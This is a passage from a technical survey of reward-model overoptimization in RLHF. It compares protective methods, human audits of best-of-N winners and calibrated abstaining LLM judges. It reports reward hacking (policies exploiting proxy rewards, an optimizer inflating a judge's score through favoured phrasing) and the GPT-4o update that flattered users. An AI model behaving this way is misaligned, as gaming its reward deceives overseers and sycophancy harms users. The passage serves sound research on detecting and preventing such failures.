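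SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this factor is −0.5 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. Training therefore makes the first response less likely, even though its score is above average. In each batch, the method sets $\varepsilon$ so that a chosen share of responses has a negative factor.

"Certified" here means stable under small changes in the reward model's parameters, and the exact formula covers only the final layer. Ono and colleagues prove that a first-order estimate of the radius for changes to all parameters is never larger than the final-layer radius, so a smaller change elsewhere in the network might flip the sign. The certificate doesn't involve the raters, so a response can have a large radius even when the reward model scores it wrongly.

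If $w$ is the final layer's weight vector, then $A_j = w\cdot(h_j - \bar h)$, so the radius is the length of $w$ times the absolute cosine of the angle between $w$ and $h_j - \bar h$. It is largest when a response differs from the rest of its group only along $w$, the direction that changes the score. An optimizer that learned to move features only in that direction would produce responses with the largest possible radius, whether or not people liked them.

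In the experiments, however, responses with larger radii were more likely to have an advantage of the same sign under the proxy and gold models. The radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the same under random changes to the whole network. During training on a summarization task, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses stayed around 60 percent with SignCert-PO and dropped toward chance level, 50 percent, without it.

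### A comparison of the methods

Ono and colleagues tested four protective methods on summarization and AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the gold model rated the trained policy's response above one written by a person. "No protection" means a variant of GRPO with a small KL penalty. Column headings give the policy's base model and its size in billions of parameters.

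| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1 | Summaries, Qwen 1.5 | Summaries, Pythia 2.8 | Summaries, Qwen 3 | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5 | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| No protection | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
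| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

BSPO did much worse than in its own paper. It had the best result in one column, but it did worse than unprotected training in two others, and on AlpacaFarm it ended below the starting policy. The ensemble beat unprotected training only on AlpacaFarm. It may have been at a disadvantage because its three reward models were made smaller so that their combined size matched the single model's.

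SignCert-PO scored best in five of the six columns, but its inventors ran the comparison, and many entries for the other methods come from a single run. The gold model also changed with policy size, and was GPT-4.1 Nano for the two larger sizes on summarization and the larger one on AlpacaFarm. The researchers chose every method's settings by its gold win rate, which makes every protective method look easier to use than it would be with human raters.

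No method made a KL penalty unnecessary. With the smallest Pythia model and a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with and without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, the gold reward was higher with SignCert-PO. Its final gold reward at 0.01 was also higher than the run without it reached at any time, so stopping that run at its peak would not have matched it. By contrast, Gao and colleagues saw KL penalties change only where a run stopped.

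### Moving the reward model toward the policy

Off-policy corrected reward modeling, from Ackermann and colleagues, changes the reward model instead of constraining the policy as the methods above do. It alternates between training the policy against the current reward model and retraining that model on the original comparisons, weighting each comparison by the density ratios of its two responses. It needs no new responses or ratings.

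The weights direct the reward model's limited capacity to the responses that now matter, but they also make the data less informative. In the three-response example, the optimized policy has a coverage coefficient of 5.05. Each comparison involves two responses, so 10,000 weighted comparisons are equivalent to about $10{,}000/5.05^2 \approx 390$ unweighted ones. Raising each weight to a power below one reduces this loss. With a power of one half, the 10,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 3,200, but the reward model then fits a distribution between the old policy and the new one.

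The resulting policies outperformed standard reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization on a summarization task and a chatbot task. But reweighting, like conformal weights, cannot make up for missing judgments.

### Pessimism's Paradox

*Pessimism's Paradox* challenges the idea that a cautious start makes later optimization safer. Its experiment first trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter language model on UltraFeedback with direct preference optimization. Each copy used a different value of $\beta$, the coefficient that holds the policy near the reference: 0.310, 1.000 or 2.379. The experiment then trained each copy on GSM8K math problems with reinforcement learning, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. The true reward was the share of correct answers.

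To measure damage, the researchers divide the proxy reward and the true reward at each step by their respective absolute starting values, then subtract the scaled true reward from the scaled proxy reward. They add up this gap over training, counting only the steps where it is positive. The total rose with $\beta$, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

The proposed explanation is that a high $\beta$ narrows the range of responses the policy produces. The reward models disagree more about these responses, and reinforcement learning exploits the disagreement. The average disagreement did rise, from 1.80 to 2.09.

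The evidence for this chain is weak. Entropy, which measures how varied a policy's output is, was nearly the same for all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82. According to the proposition in the main text, entropy cannot rise with $\beta$, but according to the proof in the appendix, it cannot fall. Neither is true in general. In the three-response example, the optimized policy's entropy rises from 0.80 nats at $\beta = 1$ to 1.10 at $\beta = 2$, then falls toward the reference policy's 0.90 as $\beta$ grows.

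The gap used to measure damage can be positive even when the true reward rises, as long as the proxy grows more in relative terms. The gap was negative for most of training, which means that the true reward did relatively better than the proxy. It went as low as −3 million for the lowest $\beta$. This could happen if the first batch contained no correct answers, because the formula would then divide later accuracy by a constant of about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, turning an accuracy of 36 percent into 3 million. In that case, the most extreme values in the experiment would come from a policy that improved.

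The design also does not isolate the effect of offline training. The penalty during reinforcement learning was proportional to the same $\beta$, so the three policies differed in both phases.

The paper fits the curve $a\beta^b + c$ to the three totals and uses it to recommend a $\beta$ of at most 1.082. The curve has three adjustable constants, so it fits three points exactly, and the paper acknowledges that this is no evidence for the formula. The perfect rank correlation is weak evidence, since three unrelated numbers fall in the predicted order one time in six. The correlations of $\beta$ with distance and disagreement cited earlier come from the same three policies. A more convincing test would keep the later penalty fixed, run many settings several times each, and report how many math problems the policies got right.

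## Audits, human ratings and deployed systems

Experiments with gold models measure overoptimization by replacing the human raters with a network. A developer can also measure it directly by asking people to rate responses the optimizer chooses. Such an audit needs no hull, density estimate or assumption about the shape of the reward, but its usefulness depends on how many human ratings it needs and how long the result stays valid.

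In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) answer both questions for any search that screens N candidates with a learned score and keeps the highest-scoring one, the winner. They have laboratory experiments and machine learning in mind, but their mathematics also covers best-of-N selection, with human ratings as the measurements.

### Average accuracy and the winner

A reward model can be accurate on average and still give its highest score to a bad response. Suppose half of 1,000 responses are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the model scores them all correctly except for one worthless response, which it scores at 1.1. Its R-squared, the share of variance in true quality that it explains, is 0.995, but the response it scores highest is worthless. Conversely, a model that gives scores of 0 and 11 to two responses worth 0 and 1 picks the right one despite an R-squared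 of −199.

Even when errors average zero, the highest-scoring candidate's score is too high on average, as it was for the ten untried actions in offline reinforcement learning. If all candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average over-prediction for this winner is 2.5σ with 100 candidates and 3.2σ with 1,000. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, the figure for 1,000 candidates falls to 2.3σ. Ma and Zhao prove that the average over-prediction with N candidates never exceeds $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$ if the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, even if they are correlated.

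Rare, large errors can do more damage. Suppose the model badly over-scores 0.1 percent of responses, and a developer screens 1,000. The chance that at least one of them is badly over-scored is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

If one in 1,000 responses is bad but the learned reward scores it above all the good ones, a system that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates will pick a bad response 63 percent of the time. With 16 candidates, the figure is 1.6 percent. A test on 1,000 random responses would contain no bad response 37 percent of the time, so it could easily miss the problem.

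If a fraction $p$ of responses is badly over-scored, the winner is one of them with probability at most $1-(1-p)^N$. This is never more than $Np$, the same limit the quantilizer bound gives.

### Rating winners instead of random samples

Ma and Zhao recommend an audit that imitates deployment. For each new prompt, the developer samples N responses, selects the one the reward model scores highest, and asks a person to rate only that response. If 300 selected responses include no failures, the failure rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, because a rate of 1 percent would produce 300 successes in a row with probability $0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%$. One failure in the 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6 percent.

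Random sampling requires far more ratings to give the same assurance. With N = 1,000, the developer would have to show that the model badly over-scores at most one response in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 ratings without a failure.

The audit assumes that its prompts resemble those in deployment, that the developer fixes the number of ratings in advance, and that raters recognize failures. It also does not show whether the model passed over a much better response. Certifying that it rarely does so takes far more ratings. With N = 100 and a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, Ma and Zhao's audit needs at least 5,990, and they prove that no other design can greatly reduce this number in the worst case.

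Setting a floor on the winner's quality takes fewer ratings. The developer rates 120 winners and uses the twelfth-lowest rating as the floor. With 95 percent confidence, at most 20 percent of later winners will fall below it. This holds for any reward model, although the floor will be low if the model is poor. If the ratings are noisy, with standard deviation σ, the developer can lower the floor by about 2.4σ, and the limit on later winners below it becomes 25 percent.

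### Tests with known answers

Ma and Zhao tested the approach on three search problems for which they knew every candidate's true value. The candidates were 1,152 settings of one learning algorithm, 576 settings of another, and 15,625 neural network designs. They fitted 432 models to predict performance, 216 on random examples and 216 on examples from the worse half of the candidates. For each model, they recorded how much performance a developer would lose by taking the predicted best of 100 candidates.

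The audit measures how often a new random candidate beats the winner of a separate pool by more than a set margin. The table gives two rank correlations with the performance lost, one for this audit and one for R-squared.

| Problem and training examples | Audit, large budget | Audit, 120 rounds | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm, random | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| First algorithm, worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
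| Second algorithm, random | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Second algorithm, worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Network designs, random | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Network designs, worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The audit's high correlations are unsurprising because the audit samples the same selection process whose results it predicts. The more useful finding is that R-squared was a fair guide on one problem but a poor one on another, and the two cases could not be told apart from the R-squared value alone.

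Audits of random candidates can both overstate and understate how often the selected candidate is over-scored. Two linear models trained by the same recipe over-scored 24.7 and 25.2 percent of random candidates. When choosing from 1,000 candidates, one model never picked an over-scored candidate, while the other always did. A certificate for one trained model is therefore weak evidence about another, even one trained by the same recipe.

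The experiments also show how badly conformal calibration can fail under selection. With 120 measurements and a nominal error rate of 20 percent, conformal lower bounds failed for 12 to 23 percent of random candidates, about as intended, but for 99 percent of winners in the worst of 16 configurations. The floors from audited winners failed for 4 to 15 percent of later winners.

Ma and Zhao also looked for warning signs that need no new measurements. They called a model malign if the candidate it picked from 1,000 was over-scored more than half the time. Among 60 linear models, the distance from the ten highest-scoring candidates to the nearest training examples separated malign models from the rest with a score of 0.97, where chance is 0.5. The amount by which the top prediction exceeded the best training value scored 0.996. For 60 models built from decision trees, the same two measures scored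 0.35 and 0.37, although only seven of those models were malign. Distance from the rated data can therefore work well as a warning for one type of model and fail for another. The test included no neural networks.

### When a certificate lapses

An audit certifies one trained reward model on one source of candidates. Retraining the model voids the certificate, and changing the source weakens it. If the change shifts the probability of any event by at most $\beta$, the failure rate with $N$ candidates can rise by up to $N\beta$. With 100 candidates, a shift of 1 percentage point therefore makes the worst-case bound vacuous.

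The measured effect was much milder. When Ma and Zhao mixed weaker network designs into the pool, the share of winners falling below their certified floors first exceeded the 20 percent limit at a shift of about 20 percent, where it reached up to 22 percent. A new audit with 120 measurements restored the guarantee in all 48 cases they tried.

For best-of-N with a fixed policy and reward model, a certificate can remain valid as long as the prompts stay similar. In reinforcement learning, the policy that generates the candidates changes with every update, so an audit of one version does not cover the next. The developer can still audit the final version before release. That audit uses ordinary responses from the final policy instead of best-of-N winners, because training has already done the selection.

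### Human ratings of optimized text

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using one reward model and KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimization improved them. With stronger optimization, the reward model predicted further gains while people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Labelers working for the same project supplied both the training comparisons and the final judgments, so most of the gap between the model's scores and human judgments is probably extrapolation error.

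Bai and colleagues at Anthropic responded to this problem in 2022 with repeated rating rounds, after finding that reward models were less reliable at high scores, where they had few examples. Roughly every week, they trained a new reward model and new policies, collected comparisons of the latest policies' responses, and added these to the data. In a controlled test, they trained one policy on the original data and another on the same number of comparisons from a mixture that included newer rounds. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, so the benefit came from which responses people rated rather than the number of comparisons.

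Having people rate only the highest-scoring responses may delay certification. Ma and Zhao simulated a search over 12,000 candidates with eight features and compared ways of choosing which ones to measure. When they measured random candidates, they needed 600 training examples before they could certify selection quality. They needed 1,800 when they always measured the candidates with the highest predictions, because the model learned too little about the alternatives.

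In a simpler simulation, replacing a faulty model's highest predictions with true values restored the certificate after 50 to 530 corrections, while 6,400 random corrections never did. But this repair works only on a fixed list of candidates, and a language model keeps producing new text. Ratings of winners therefore seem most valuable for auditing reward models, while a more varied sample seems most valuable for training them.

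### Model judges that abstain

Auditing every new version with human raters is expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. Ma and Zhao show how this can go wrong with a simple example in which a model ranks the worse of two candidates higher and the procedure counts each of its predictions as a measurement. Repeating the predictions narrows the confidence intervals until the procedure certifies the worse candidate without any real measurements. A judge's verdicts can therefore support a certificate only if people have checked the judge.

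*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) calibrates a judge against human comparisons and lets it abstain when its confidence is too low. As in Certified Safety Curation, the procedure starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it until a test fails. A threshold passes this test if an upper confidence limit on the judge's rate of disagreement with people is within the target. With a 10 percent target and 90 percent confidence, a threshold that accepts 100 of the calibration comparisons passes if the judge disagrees with people on at most five.

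To estimate confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt a language model judge several times with different examples of human preferences and average its answers. If a small model's confidence is too low, a larger one judges the comparison, and if the largest model's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78 percent of the time. With a target of 85 percent agreement, the system judged 63 percent of the comparisons and met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data, consistent with its guarantee of 90 percent. People also disagreed with one another more often on the comparisons where the system abstained.

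*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents each pair of responses to the judge in both orders and treats inconsistent answers as uncertainty. Its rule would allow nine disagreements in 100 accepted comparisons instead of five, because it limits the error rate on average over calibration sets, not with high confidence for each one. With an error limit of 10 percent on the MT-Bench comparisons, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave a verdict on 25 percent of them, and one with 70 billion on 54 percent. At a limit of 5 percent, these figures fell to 2 and 7 percent, which would leave people to judge nearly all the comparisons.

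The same researchers extend the idea to factual answers in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026). When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web and tries again before it abstains. The proof covers a pair of confidence thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure picks the best of many pairs, so the researchers also report a stricter version that corrects for this selection. The guarantee in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) holds only in the limit of many tasks, so the paper checks each certificate on tasks not used for calibration.

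All of these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this assumption by calibrating their system on some chatbots' responses and using it to judge other chatbots' responses. The system still met its targets more than 90 percent of the time. But changing the chatbot is a milder departure than optimizing against the judge. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automated optimizer raised a judge's score from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by imitating phrasing that the judge favored, without improving the work.

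Abstention protects little against a judge that is confidently wrong. Judges can share errors, as reward models in an ensemble can, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that discarding the cases on which judges disagree can keep those on which they are confidently wrong.

*Certified by Abstention* (2026) tested a math-solution checker that can abstain, under moderate selection pressure. The researchers calibrated it on ordinary solutions and then applied it to the highest-scoring of up to 32 candidates. The error rate among accepted solutions exceeded the target in at most 5.6 percent of repetitions, mostly because the checker usually accepted nothing. Only one pairing of checker and language model improved steadily as the number of candidates grew. So a low error rate among accepted solutions doesn't show that choosing by the score still helps.

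### The GPT-4o rollback

An optimized model can pass a test on real users and still fail after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

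Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial resembled an audit of winners, since people were judging what the optimized model produced. The model probably passed because those users liked agreeable answers for the same reason that other users had given them a thumbs-up. This points to rater error more than extrapolation error, as in the earlier example of flattery, so a boundary around the rated data would not have prevented the failure. The expert testers noticed the problem because they applied a different standard. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and let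 problems with a model's behavior block a release.

### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding learned rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models when it trained its 2025 model R1 on reasoning tasks. For math and programming, it used rules that check the final answer or run the code against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two reasons: neural reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. A developer who wanted to keep a reward model's certificate valid during training would also have to retrain the reward model, and would need to collect new ratings.

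DeepSeek still used reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses compared by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, so even a perfect certificate would have covered agreement with DeepSeek-V3, not with people. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. For the earlier DeepSeek-V3, the company had tried another precaution by including the reasoning behind each score in the reward model's training data, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

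DeepSeek presents a training run as evidence of reward hacking because the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces programming problems falls. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 66,000 pairs contained no reasoning questions, so programming performance is not the gold reward for the helpfulness model. The policy may have become more helpful in conversation while losing some programming skill. Human ratings of its conversational responses throughout the run would have tested this.

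### Separating the two kinds of error

Companies choose which failures to describe, so their reports cannot show how common such failures are. Neither OpenAI's account nor DeepSeek's plot includes a comparison run that changes only the reward. Neither measures how far the optimized responses had moved from the rated data. Without these, it is hard to tell whether a model left the region its raters had covered or learned the raters' mistakes within that region.

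A small follow-up study could often distinguish bad extrapolation by the reward model from flawed ratings. The developer would take high-scoring responses from the failed model and ask the original raters to judge them under the original instructions, without showing them the scores. If the raters disagree with the scores, the reward model extrapolated badly, and new ratings or a tighter constraint on the policy should help. If they agree, the ratings are at fault, and the developer needs different raters or instructions.
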